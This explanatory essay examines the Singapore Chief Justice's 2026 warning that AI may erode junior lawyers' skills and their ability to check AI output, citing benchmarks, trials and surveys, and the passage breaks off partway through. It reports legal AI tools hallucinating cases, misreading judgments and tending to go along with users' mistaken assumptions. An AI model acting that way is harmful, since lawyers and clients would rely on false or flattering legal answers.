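# The Singapore Chief Justice's 2026 warning that AI may erode young lawyers' skills

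## What did the Chief Justice say, and in what setting?

On 12 January 2026, Sundaresh Menon, the Chief Justice of Singapore, warned that artificial intelligence (AI) may take away the work through which lawyers learn their basic skills. He added that the resulting loss of skill may make lawyers worse at checking what AI produces. He was speaking at the Opening of the Legal Year, an annual ceremony at the Supreme Court, to judges, lawyers and guests from foreign courts and bar associations.

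The warning fills one paragraph, five sentences long, of the published text, Menon's *Response by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon* (2026). He began it by granting that lawyers will still have a role in a world with AI, "perhaps even a greater role than before", and that AI will power more and more tools to help them. Then he turned to the risks. Taken apart, the passage contains four claims:

1. AI may "affect or even compromise" the development of foundational skills, by which he meant legal research, analysis, drafting and reasoning. He called this a "real possibility".
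2. AI is increasingly displacing the opportunities lawyers have to develop these skills.
3. As that happens, "we should expect skills degradation to take place".
4. The degradation may reach as far as lawyers' ability to check whether AI's work is accurate.

The Chief Justice treated the displacement of practice as already under way and the decline in skill as something to expect, but he said only that the decline "may" impair checking. He gave no figures or sources for these claims, though he had supported his discussion of lawyers leaving practice, a few paragraphs earlier, with survey results and footnotes. He is well placed to make such a forecast, but it needs testing against evidence from elsewhere.

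The word "degradation" also covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. A lawyer who once researched well may get rusty after years of leaving research to AI, while one who started work after AI arrived may never have learned to research well. Menon's references to "development" and lost opportunities point mostly to the failure to acquire skills, but his wording includes both problems.

In this paragraph of his remarks, Menon spoke of lawyers in general and of "our ability" to check AI's output, without singling out young lawyers. The warning is relevant to them because they do much of the work in question, and because Menon had said shortly before that generative AI will upend how the profession trains and develops its members.

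The Chief Justice concluded that the profession should focus on ensuring that lawyers can "manage, harness and remain in control of AI" and get the most out of it. He did not propose banning AI or slowing its adoption. Later in the speech, he described how the courts he leads use AI. The Small Claims Tribunals, where most people appear without a lawyer, have worked since 2023 with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for legal work. The tribunals first offered users machine translation of court documents, and in late 2025 they added case summaries for the magistrates and then for the parties.

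(Anyone looking up the speech on the courts' website, under the title *Response delivered at the Opening of The Legal Year 2026*, will find the sentence about AI tools garbled there. The PDF has it whole.)

### The speaker and the occasion

As Chief Justice, Menon has headed Singapore's judiciary since 6 November 2012 and will retire on 26 February 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Retirement of Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon and Appointment of Justice Sushil Nair* (2026). His successor, Sushil Nair, will be in office for most of the profession's response to the warning. Nair spent 35 years in legal practice before joining the bench in April 2025, and was among the new judges Menon welcomed in this speech.

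Three people speak at the ceremony: the Attorney-General, the president of the Law Society (the lawyers' professional body) and the Chief Justice, who replies to the other two. So Menon's text is titled "Response", and he repeatedly referred to what his colleagues had just said. The 2026 ceremony also opened the bicentennial year of the Second Charter of Justice, the 1826 charter that brought English law to Singapore. A good part of Menon's speech dealt with the celebrations, family courts and help for people who represent themselves.

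### How a Singapore lawyer qualifies, and what juniors do

The Singapore Institute of Legal Education (SILE) administers much of the route into legal practice. According to SILE's *Admission to the Singapore Bar*, a graduate with the legally required qualifications can join the roll as a "Lawyer (Non-Practitioner)" after taking the Part B course and passing its examinations. Lawyers at this stage are officers of the court but may not apply for a practising certificate, the annual licence to practise. To do so, they must normally complete 12 months of practice training and be admitted as advocates and solicitors.

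Practice training is the part of this route most relevant to Menon's warning, since it is where the state requires beginners to learn by doing real work. According to SILE's *Practice Training Period*, trainees at law firms must work in two practice areas, one on the advocate's side (such as civil or criminal litigation) and one on the solicitor's side (such as company work, real estate or wills). They complete a checklist of tasks for each area and another for general legal skills. A supervising solicitor reviews their progress every three months for the first nine months. They also take short courses on ethics and handling clients' money, and attend an advocacy workshop. Trainees in public service follow a somewhat different scheme.

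Lawyers keep learning for years after admission. Menon (2024), in *The Legal Profession*, told an earlier group of new lawyers that juniors had traditionally handled document review, analysis and drafting, and that this work had been one of the main ways they gained technical competence. Document review means reading through the papers in a matter to find the important ones, such as emails that help or hurt a client in a lawsuit, or a supplier's contract with a clause that could spoil the purchase of a company. A junior may also look up how courts have decided similar cases, write a memo on the answer, and prepare the first draft of a letter or agreement for a senior to correct. Clients pay for the memo or draft, but they aren't billed separately for what the junior learns by producing it.

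### Generative AI and its mistakes

Generative AI is software that produces text or other content on request, such as a research memo or a draft contract. The systems that write text use large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and build an answer piece by piece, basing each piece on what came before. This makes them quick and fluent at several of the jobs just described. In the same 2024 speech, Menon listed summarising, producing documents, drafting and due diligence (investigating a company before a deal) as areas where AI had already made progress or soon would.

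An AI system can write fluently and still present a false statement as fact, an error known as a hallucination. The standard legal example is a court case that does not exist, complete with parties, a date and a citation. Other errors are harder to spot, as when the system cites a real case for something the judge never decided. Some legal products reduce the problem by fetching documents first and basing the answer on them, but a lawyer who wants to rely on the answer still has to verify it against the statutes, the judgments and the facts of the matter. Menon thought the ability to do this verification might suffer.

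### Four workstreams and a worry about people leaving

Menon presented the warning as one item in a larger programme. At a symposium in July 2025 he had proposed that public bodies and the profession work together on several fronts, and in January he went through four of these "workstreams":

- Education: give new lawyers a sense of practice as a demanding craft, update law school for an era of generative AI, and make continuing education for practitioners more useful.
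- AI: recognise what it may do to lawyers' skills, and keep lawyers in control of it. The warning belongs here.
- Mental wellness: take the stress on young lawyers seriously and stop treating it as a sign of fragility.
- Work abroad: look for growth in the rest of Asia, the Middle East and Africa.

He also announced a committee on the future of the profession, whose direction he and the Minister for Law would set together.

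Earlier in the speech, Menon raised his concern about attrition, the departure of lawyers from practice. He reported that in surveys of new lawyers in 2024 and 2025, about 60% of respondents thought they would probably leave legal practice within five years. Menon (2025) had explained in his symposium address, *The Future of the Legal Profession*, that "leaving practice" included moving to a company's in-house legal team, a university or another kind of legal service provider. Slightly more than a third expected to leave the profession altogether. Young lawyers in other countries have similar expectations. Menon cited a 2022 International Bar Association survey of more than 3,000 young lawyers around the world, in which half thought they would leave their current job within five years and a fifth thought they would leave the profession.

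Early-career lawyers' stated plans are also a poor guide to what they later do. Edwin Tong, the Minister for Law, made this point to Parliament in May in *Improving Work Conditions for Legal Professionals* (Tong, 2026). He was answering a question about a newer survey, which the press had reported as showing that one in three new lawyers was likely to quit the profession within three years. The Singapore Academy of Law, which runs much of the profession's training, had let respondents tick more than one option. Of 289 respondents in employment, 85 ticked leaving the profession, but only 8 ticked that option alone. Tong also cited the ministry's records of actual careers from 2015 to 2024, in which about six in ten lawyers were still practising in law firms after five years and four in ten after ten years. He described attrition as stable over the decade. If the newest lawyers behave like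 those before them, about 40% will have left the law firms after five years, well below the 60% who expected to leave practice.

Lawyers hardly mention AI among their reasons for leaving. Menon said in 2025 that around 80% of those thinking of leaving their current jobs cited workload or poor work-life balance. The next most common reasons were pay, mental wellbeing, workplace culture, inflexible arrangements and a lack of guidance or mentorship. The Law Society of Singapore's *Infographic Highlights of the Sustainability Report* (2026) presents a larger study, for which the consultancy Anthro Insights collected 855 survey responses and conducted 31 interviews over four years. According to the news site Mothership's (2026) summary, the pressures came from court timelines, clients' expectations, billing models, norms set by senior lawyers, and the ideas about practice that students bring from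 law school.

Attrition and the loss of skill are separate problems with largely separate causes so far, but both are affected by how much practice and guidance juniors get. In the January speech, Menon said that disputes had grown so complex and costly that young advocates had fewer chances to develop their craft. The previous year, he had explained that clients paying large fees want a senior lawyer on their case, and a junior may spend years on research and administrative work. He also said that remote working had reduced the everyday contact that leads to mentoring. Neither the cost and complexity of disputes nor remote working has much to do with AI. If Singapore's young advocates are less skilled in ten years, it will be hard to say how much of that AI caused, because they were getting less practice in court before it arrived.

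### What the other speakers said, and what the newspaper led with

The Attorney-General, Lucien Wong, is the government's chief legal adviser and its public prosecutor. Wong (2026), in *Opening of the Legal Year 2026*, described an office of about 400 legal officers that already uses AI every day. They have commercial tools such as Harvey and others that an in-house team built, partly for national security reasons. The in-house tools are CaseEdge, which summarises judgments and will soon retrieve precedents and answer legal questions; Prollie, a chatbot for criminal law and procedure; and Cadet, which reviews Singapore's treaty commitments. Prosecutors also use AI to help draft the statement of facts in simple cases where the accused pleads guilty. Wong wants all his officers to be "AI-fluent".

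These tools do some of the work that Menon called foundational, but Wong sounded much less worried about this. He argued that clients mostly want to know what to do, and that they need a person with experience and discernment to tell them. He wanted senior officers to pass on professional values and skills he considered uniquely human, such as interviewing witnesses, cross-examining and negotiating. He did not include research or drafting among those skills, though he said officers would still have to work hard to learn the technical side. He recalled marking up documents into the small hours as a young lawyer. He said nobody needs to do that now to become a lawyer, but a good lawyer has to be willing to. AI will now do most of the proof-reading, he said, "for better or worse". He said those nights left him with a habit of proof-reading restaurant menus, but he did not say whether they taught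 him anything else that his juniors will miss.

In *Opening of the Legal Year 2026 Speech* (Tan, 2026), Law Society president Tan Cheng Han came closer to Menon's subject. He said his greatest concern was that technology would probably reduce the need for the kind of work many lawyers, especially juniors, do today. But he focused on jobs, asking whether the profession was bound to get much smaller and how that would affect careers, the supply of future senior lawyers and the law schools. Menon was asking what the lawyers who remain will be able to do. A firm could keep all its juniors and still face the problem Menon described if AI did the tasks that used to teach them. Tan also worried that lawyers without access to good tools would serve their clients less well. He proposed broadening lawyers into business advisers, starting with courses in accounting and finance, and was confident that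 the profession would adapt.

Selina Lum reported on the ceremony for The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily. *Law Minister and Chief Justice to co-lead committee to tackle lawyer attrition* (Lum, 2026) opened with the 60% figure and the reasons new lawyers gave for wanting to leave, then turned to the new committee. AI's impact was in the headline alongside attrition, but the warning about skills came well down the story, after the commemorative medallion and the plans for a new judicial precinct. Lum quoted the sentence about degradation and the checking of AI's work, but left out Menon's remark that lawyers might have a greater role than before.

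## Why would losing routine work weaken a lawyer's ability to check AI?

A lawyer who checks an AI memo has to repeat some of the work that went into it: finding the law, reading it, and working out how it applies to the client. Menon argues that people learn to do this early in their careers by practising on small, often dull tasks. If AI does these tasks, new lawyers may have to check its work without having learned how.

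Menon left most of this reasoning out of his January 2026 speech, but he had given it at the July 2025 symposium. He said there that juniors will get fewer chances to learn from document review and drafting, because generative AI excels at both. They still need the skills, he said, because otherwise it would be "impossible for them to meaningfully evaluate the output" of the tools. In January, he made the weaker claim that the decline in skill may affect checking.

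Menon (2026), in *Corporate Counsel*, told a congress of in-house lawyers on 9 April 2026 that the tasks central to building a lawyer's craft tend to be the ones most vulnerable to automation. Eleven days later, Menon (2026), in *A Profession in Transition*, told newly admitted lawyers that it may become "uneconomic" for firms to have juniors do this work, which he listed as reading deeply, researching carefully, checking authorities (the cases and statutes that a legal argument relies on) and preparing drafts. In his view, these tasks taught habits of mind as well as technique.

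### The argument in six steps

Put together, the speeches make an argument with six steps. Different evidence would confirm or refute each one.

1. Juniors learn research, analysis, drafting and reasoning by repeating basic tasks. If this is right, juniors who have done more of these tasks should have better skills than equally able juniors who have done fewer. If a few months of good teaching worked as well as years of practice, the argument would fail here.
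2. AI is good at those tasks. In July 2025 Menon cited a study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI tools, in which four legal AI tools outperformed lawyers at summarising documents and analysing transcripts. Evidence that lawyers spend as long correcting the tools as they save by using them would count against this step.
3. Firms stop giving the tasks to juniors. Time sheets would show whether they have. This doesn't follow automatically from AI being good at the work, because a firm could keep its juniors on the task alongside the tool, or use the time saved to take on more clients.
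4. Skills weaken or never form. To find out, someone has to take the AI away and compare how well lawyers do with similar lawyers who have used it less. Equal results would refute this step, whether because the skills survive or because juniors pick them up from other work.
5. Checking AI's output needs those skills. Researchers could plant errors in memos and see who finds them. If people who are poor at research and analysis found as many as people who are good at it, this step would be false.
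6. So lawyers get worse at checking. This follows from the other five unless something makes up for the loss, such as training in checking itself. Giving the same flawed memos to each year's new lawyers would show whether it was happening.

A firm could find out within a month or so how its juniors spend their time, but it would need years to discover whether they have failed to develop their skills. By then, some of those juniors will be supervising others.

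### How the concern developed

Menon raised the training problem in a speech on 11 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. He said the profession needed new ways to give juniors their skills "as much of their early formative work becomes mechanised" (Singapore Academy of Law, 2025). He also expected many entry-level jobs to disappear. Law firms have traditionally been shaped like pyramids, with a few partners above many juniors, but he said they might come to look more like rockets, with a narrow core of lawyers flanked by technology specialists.

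That August, in *Answering the Call in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Menon (2023) told new lawyers that they have a duty to verify that everything AI produces is accurate and up to date. They owe their clients reasonable competence and must not put false statements of law or fact to a court. He also warned them about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, but he did not discuss whether they would have the skill to check it.

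In November, Menon (2023) returned to training in *SAL 35th Anniversary Dinner Welcome Address*, saying that AI was already augmenting or replacing much of the basic work that had been "a vital means" of developing young lawyers. The following April, Menon (2024), in *The Transformation of Litigation and the Litigator of the Future*, predicted that litigators would turn to AI instead of juniors for research and drafting, and that firms would save a good deal of money in the short term. He expected litigation teams to have fewer juniors as a result, which he said had serious implications for training, but he left those for another occasion. By July 2025 he had connected training to the need to check what AI produces, because lawyers were losing the work that would teach them to do it.

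In October 2026 Menon was stressing human judgment, as the title of the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) indicates. That emphasis doesn't by itself change the argument, because in April he had said that basic tasks helped lawyers develop professional judgment. If he was right, lawyers can't skip those tasks and go straight to exercising judgment.

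### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

On 9 April Menon separated the two problems that the word "degradation" had covered in January. He warned that lawyers who treat AI as infallible may lose skills they already have, allowing their critical thinking, expertise and judgment "to fade away". He separately warned that younger lawyers may fail to acquire skills because they may not get the formative tasks.

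To detect skill loss, researchers would test experienced lawyers without AI, let them work with it for a year or two, then test them again without it and compare each lawyer's two scores. New lawyers have no earlier score, so researchers would have to compare them with other new lawyers who trained with less AI. This comparison is harder to make fairly because the two groups may have gone to different law schools or joined different kinds of firm.

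The remedies differ too. An experienced lawyer who has become rusty will probably recover quickly by doing some research by hand every month, but someone who never learned needs the original training in some form. The experienced lawyer is also more likely to notice the problem because they remember doing the work well. A junior who has always used AI may have little idea of what thorough research feels like.

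The failure to acquire skills may also stay hidden for longer, because a firm's seniors who trained before AI can catch what the juniors miss. More mistakes would get through once those seniors retire and the juniors take over the checking.

Some of the evidence cited for the warning concerns a third problem: lawyers not bothering to check. Menon mentioned a global survey of nearly 50,000 workers in which 46% critically evaluated AI's output only "rarely or sometimes". The survey did not measure whether they could have found the errors. In 2023, Menon described two New York lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They said in their defence that they had not imagined a piece of technology could do that. They could have avoided the mistake by looking the cases up, which doesn't require years of document review.

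### Three errors in one memo

Suppose a company sold ovens to a restaurant seven years ago and the restaurant still owes most of the price. The company asks a junior lawyer in Singapore whether it can still sue. The junior asks an AI system, which produces a tidy memo. The memo's answer is that a claim on a contract must start within six years, that the six years ran from the day the ovens arrived, and that the company is too late. It cites two cases in support. (The example is made up, though the law in it is ordinary.)

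The first case doesn't exist. The junior searches for it in a legal database, finds nothing, and strikes it out. This takes access to the database and the sense to look, but not much legal skill. An early Singapore example was discovered the same way. According to Menon, a person without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to write submissions containing fabricated cases, and the opposing lawyer couldn't find them and told the court.

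The second case is real, but the memo misstates it. In the judgment, the six years ran from the day payment fell due, 60 days after delivery. A citation search will find the case, with the right parties and year, and so may make the junior more confident in the memo. To catch the error, the junior has to open the judgment and read it well enough to tell what the judge decided from what one side argued. The 60 days make no difference to a debt this old, but they would have determined whether the company could sue if the ovens had arrived six years and one month ago.

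The memo also leaves out an exception. When a debtor pays part of a debt before the time limit expires, the six years start again. The restaurant paid a small instalment three years ago, so the company can still sue. A citation search won't reveal the omission, because the memo doesn't mention the exception. The junior has to know or suspect that the time limit has exceptions, read the rest of the statute, and think to ask the client whether the restaurant ever paid anything. This takes research and analysis, and missing the exception is the error that would cost the client its money.

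The argument that weaker skills lead to weaker checking is shaky for invented cases and much stronger for omissions. Although people can often judge work they could not have produced themselves, a lawyer who is looking for what a memo left out needs some idea of the right answer from another source, and getting that idea is most of the work of writing the memo. Menon also pointed out that legal AI tools do worse on novel questions and on research that spans several countries. A junior checking such an answer will usually have less to compare it with.

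### Did routine work teach as much as he says?

Menon's main evidence that routine work trained lawyers is that lawyers have trained that way for generations. He knows the profession well, and most senior lawyers would probably agree with him. But nearly all of them did routine work, including those who never became very good, so we can't tell from their careers how they would have turned out without it. They may have learned more from a senior's corrections, or from watching a good advocate prepare a case, than from reading documents.

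Menon has himself doubted the value of some of the hours juniors spend on routine work. In a May 2023 speech published by the Singapore Academy of Law, he said that juniors could better invest the "countless hours" they once spent reviewing documents if software did a large part of the job. In July 2025, he complained about how long young litigators spend on research and said there was "no substitute for being on one's feet" in court, which suggests that research doesn't teach them everything they need.

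The tasks also differ a lot in how much they are likely to teach. A junior learns about contracts by drafting one and getting a partner's corrections, but may learn nothing more from sorting emails by relevance after the first week. If AI mostly takes over the sorting, the loss may be small, and juniors may even learn more with the time they get back. Menon's case is much stronger if AI takes over research and first drafts, which are the tasks he has named most often.

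Many lawyers share his worry. Menon cited a January 2026 survey of almost 900 UK legal professionals by LexisNexis, a company that sells legal research tools. It found that 72% were concerned that lawyers who use AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning and argumentation skills, and 69% worried that new lawyers may lack skills in verification and checking sources. Some respondents presumably supervise juniors and have seen their work, but the survey recorded only their concerns and did not test juniors' skills.

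### Could juniors learn by checking?

Juniors who spend their days checking AI's work may learn from it. Menon's list of formative tasks includes checking authorities, which juniors did long before AI. He also told the new lawyers in April that some of them may help oversee their firms' use of AI, including by checking its outputs. A junior who checked the oven memo properly would have read a judgment, worked through a statute and questioned a client, all of which is useful training.

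Reviewing an AI-drafted memo gives a junior lawyer different practice from writing one from scratch. The junior starts with the question, the relevant cases and their order already chosen, and so gets practice in testing someone else's answer but less in working out where to begin. Reading a confidently worded answer first may also make it harder to think of what the memo left out. And a beginner who misses an error learns nothing from it unless someone more experienced points it out.

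The bigger difficulty is that careful checking takes time. Checking trains a junior well when it involves going back to the sources and following the reasoning through, but that can take nearly as long as writing the memo. A firm that bought the AI to save time will be tempted to allow only twenty minutes to look at the citations. The junior would then learn little beyond how to catch invented cases. Whether checking can replace the old practice therefore depends partly on how much of the saved time firms will give up. On 9 April Menon suggested that firms require juniors to do some tasks with little or no AI, which he called "deliberate friction".

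### What had weakened training before AI

Menon blames some of young advocates' lost practice on the growing complexity and cost of disputes, which began well before generative AI. In 2024 he cited a prosecution for stock market manipulation whose trial took 169 days and whose written decision ran to almost 900 pages. Even a road accident claim had required the court to study speed and location data from Strava, a fitness app. According to figures Menon quoted in 2025, the median time to judgment in London's Commercial Court rose from 450 days in 2020 to 786 in 2024.

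Juniors' access to teaching was also uneven. In November 2023 Menon said that some larger firms could afford thorough in-house training while others struggled to match it. He thought that working apart from their seniors during the pandemic may also have held juniors back. Billing targets make matters worse, since clients often don't pay for the time a partner spends explaining a mistake. Menon told the July 2026 symposium that only around one in ten young lawyers had taken part in a structured mentorship programme, and that excellent lawyers are not automatically good mentors (Human Resources Online, *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon calls for deeper focus on sustainable legal careers*, 2026).

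I think AI will probably do more harm to litigators' training than the warning implies because the old apprenticeship was already in poor shape, though one could also conclude that there was less training left to lose. Litigators had already lost much of their time arguing in court, and research was a large part of what remained. If AI now does the research, they will lose that practice as well.

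Differences in training between firms also make AI's effect hard to measure. Comparing juniors at firms that use AI heavily with juniors at firms that use it little could mislead, because firms that can afford the best tools probably also have the best in-house training. Their juniors might be more skilled even if AI was hindering their learning.

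## How much junior legal work has AI taken over?

AI tools can do much of the work that juniors have traditionally learned from, and nearly all of Singapore's newest lawyers use AI. It is unclear how much work juniors have lost as a result. There is plenty of evidence on what AI can do, but less on how lawyers use it and very little on what has happened to juniors' work and jobs.

### How the tools compare with lawyers

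Menon bases his claim that AI is good at juniors' tasks mainly on two reports that Vals AI published in 2025. For the first, published in February, Vals AI compared AI tools from four companies with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks drawn from the work of large American law firms. The tasks, listed in LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), included answering questions about documents, summarising them, drawing up chronologies and redlining (marking changes to a contract).

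Harvey, the tool that Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals and prosecutors use, did best overall. It scored 94.8% on questions about documents, against 70.1% for the lawyers, and tied with them at 80.2% on chronologies, according to Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that the lawyers did better at redlining and at searching American companies' regulatory filings. Only one AI tool attempted the filings search.

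Most of these tasks involve reading what is already in the file. The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, tests skills closer to those Menon is worried about. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions on American law, with model answers. Vals AI put the questions to three specialist legal products and to ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions over two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and readiness to share for the remaining 10%.

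The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on three-quarters of the questions. AI led by an average of 31 percentage points on the questions where it did better, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 on those where they did better. The lawyers scored higher on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thought they had an edge where an answer depended on context, judgment or several jurisdictions.

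The comparison may favour AI slightly. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, as LexisNexis did from most of the first report, and at least one company in the research study was a customer of Vals AI. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lost them marks for points they left out. The questions also stated which jurisdiction to search, and nobody could ask for more facts, which the junior in the oven example had to do.

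Even so, a partner who wants a quick answer to a self-contained research question now has a good reason to ask a machine first.

### Fetching the law before answering

Many legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and bases its answer on them. If a junior asks whether a seven-year-old debt is still recoverable, the system searches a database of statutes and judgments for passages that seem relevant. It passes the best matches and the question to a language model, which writes an answer citing those passages. The model can therefore draw on more than its training data, and the junior can click through to the source.

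This makes invented cases less likely, but the search may miss the passage that matters, or the model may misread what the search finds. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues tested specialist research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters alongside GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. According to the summary in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026), the best specialist tool hallucinated on 17% of queries, and GPT-4 gave inaccurate answers on 43%. Sometimes the tools fetched the wrong documents or cited law that didn't apply. They also made reasoning errors and tended to go along with users' mistaken assumptions.

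Those rates are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still worth knowing. In the oven memo, retrieval would probably have prevented the first error, citing a case that didn't exist. The tool could still have misread the second case. And if the search had missed the rule on part payment, the memo would still have left it out, even with every citation correct.

By July 2025, specialist legal tools had little advantage over a general chatbot. In the Vals AI research study, the legal tools it tested and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy when they gave an answer. The legal tools scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the most recent law, because it searched the open web while the legal tools often searched only their own databases.

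### What happened when law students used the tools

Firms mostly give AI to lawyers to use, so experiments in which people work with the tools are a better guide to practice than those that compare AI with lawyers. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports the first randomised trial of this kind, which used GPT-4. Law students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

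Schwarcz then ran a larger trial with another team, using newer tools. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, such as writing an email to a client, drafting a contract or memo, and analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). Each student did two tasks, assigned at random, without AI and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. They did the other two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

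The trial's tasks are directly relevant to the warning. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), the trial's public registration, described them as examples of the work a junior associate normally has to do.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, found that the tools raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by between 50% and 130%. At 100%, a student gets twice as much done in an hour. Both tools also improved the quality of the work, in four of the six tasks according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which covered the working paper. The gains were especially large for persuasive letters and the analysis of complaints. Students' work with Vincent AI contained no more hallucinations than their work without AI, while o1-preview made their analysis deeper. The researchers suggested that a tool combining retrieval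 with a reasoning model could do better still. (Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. The AI companies provided free access but no money.)

These results support the claim that AI is good at juniors' tasks, but they don't show that juniors stop doing them. Every student in the trial still had to read the assignment, direct the tool and hand in the work. A later trial tested whether students keep any skill once they no longer have the AI.

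Both tools in the trial date from 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Legal products now routinely combine retrieval with reasoning models, and the best systems can search, read, draft and revise over many steps without human input. In April 2026 Menon described how Zack Shapiro, an American transactions lawyer in a two-person practice, uses AI to compete with some of the largest firms. Shapiro wrote instruction files that set out his "analytical frameworks, preferred formats, voice, and judgment", and the AI follows them when it marks up contracts and drafts the covering emails. A new junior could use the same files from the first day. Menon thought this was in some ways an ideal case, and said that even purpose-built legal tools still hallucinate. But the 2025 scores should probably be treated as a minimum for what AI can do now.

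Shapiro's files may also create a problem for training, because a junior could use them to produce work to his standard without learning how he arrived at it.

### Who uses AI, and for what

On 20 April 2026, Menon told the lawyers he was admitting that 92% of those who answered a survey five days earlier had said they already used AI in their work. This seems to be the survey behind the attrition headlines, which Tong discussed again in July in *Closing Address by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*.

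The figure doesn't measure how often they used AI or what for. A trainee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as one who gets every first draft from Harvey. *Opening Remarks by Senior Minister of State for Law and Transport* (Pillai, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters report in which 74% of professionals used AI several times a week. That figure is slightly more informative, but it also covers professionals outside law and outside Singapore.

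The Singapore Academy of Law's *Making AI Real for Young Lawyers* (2025) found that many workplaces gave young lawyers only limited access to secure, reliable tools. In a survey of legal professionals in Singapore and Malaysia that year, 17% said they were "not at all confident" about how generative AI tools work and how to use them, and 36% were unsure, as Menon reported. Some of the 92% are presumably using AI without knowing much about where it goes wrong.

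Rajah & Tann and WongPartnership, two of Singapore's largest firms, use the AI tool Harvey to draft, review and summarise documents, according to Lin in *Four ways AI is shaking up Singapore's legal practice*. In *The AI Disruption Law Firms and Companies Can't Ignore*, Stefanie Yuen Thio (2025) of TSMP, another Singapore firm, described AI as doing the memos, reviews and first drafts that juniors used to do. At a session that the Academy wrote up in *Shifting Currents of AI Shaping the Paths of Law*, a senior lawyer in the audience said that AI was now a more cost-effective substitute for some kinds of junior work.

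These lawyers are well placed to see the change, and they describe the displacement Menon warned about. But none of them gives a count of juniors' hours before and after AI, so it's hard to tell whether a typical junior has lost a tenth of the old work or most of it. Most of them also come from firms that are keen on AI. Nico Lee, who started his own, much smaller firm, Triangle Legal, uses AI while handling clients, lawsuits and the running of the business. In a practice like his, the tools may be doing work that no junior would have got anyway.

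In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the Ministry of Law had tracked if AI had reduced junior lawyers' workload or instead raised clients' expectations. In *Written Reply by Minister of Law Mr Edwin Tong SC*, Tong (2026) answered that the ministry did not directly track this. He pointed to a 2025 survey in which 90% of law firms that had recently adopted legal technology reported gains in manpower efficiency and 82% reported gains in revenue. Legal technology includes much more than generative AI, and these figures do not measure how much work junior lawyers stopped doing.

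Tong also said that AI can free up nearly 240 hours a year, but did not say for whom. For a lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year, that would be nearly 12% of their time. The harm to a junior's training would depend on whether those hours had been spent sorting files or doing research and writing first drafts.

Law firms may also lose some work altogether. Menon cited a 2025 survey in which nearly two-thirds of in-house lawyers expected to rely less on outside firms for routine tasks, and 82% expected to spend less on contract drafting and negotiation. If a company's own lawyers draft a supply agreement with AI, a junior at its law firm misses the chance to practise on it, even if the firm has never bought an AI tool, and the cause wouldn't appear in the firm's time sheets.

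### Where the 44% comes from

The most quoted figure in Singapore's discussion is that AI could automate up to 44% of legal tasks. Tong (2026) cited it in *Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*, given at a gathering of the profession in March, and added that AI can do these tasks "faster, better". Menon repeated the figure to the new lawyers in April, crediting Tong.

Tong gave no source. The number matches an estimate for the legal professions that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs published in March 2023, and this is probably where it started. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues arrived at it as follows:

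1. They took a US database, O*NET, which describes the tasks involved in more than 900 occupations.
2. They reviewed what others had written about likely uses of AI and classed 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity as open to automation.
3. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on the database's 7-point scale of difficulty.
4. They weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and complexity, which gave the share of its workload that AI might replace.
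5. They averaged the results across related occupations, counting those with more workers more heavily.

The answer for legal occupations was 44%, second only to office and administrative support at 46%. The average for all American work was 25%.

So the 44% is an estimate of how much of the work looked like something AI could do, based on assumptions the economists made a few months after ChatGPT appeared. They didn't test an AI system on any legal task, and their figure doesn't show that AI does the work faster or better. The figure also covers American occupations, and "legal" in US job statistics includes paralegals and other support staff as well as lawyers. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *44% of Investment Bankers Think They Can Make Lots of Money* (2023) complained that the method was hard to follow and that it wasn't clear which jobs the economists had counted.

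The 44% estimate may well understate what AI can do at the end of 2026, because its assumption about difficulty suited a much weaker generation of models. It's still a poor guide to how much work juniors have lost. Goldman Sachs has since estimated that only 2.5% of US employment would be at risk of displacement if companies across the economy adopted current uses of AI, a tenth of the share of work it described as exposed in 2023. People who quote the 44% as a forecast of lost work are confusing exposure with displacement.

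### Are there fewer jobs for beginners?

For evidence on jobs, Menon cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. It uses American payroll records to compare younger and older workers in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. According to Menon's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025. Employment of older workers in comparable roles grew by 6% to 9%. Young workers in less exposed fields did not fall behind in this way.

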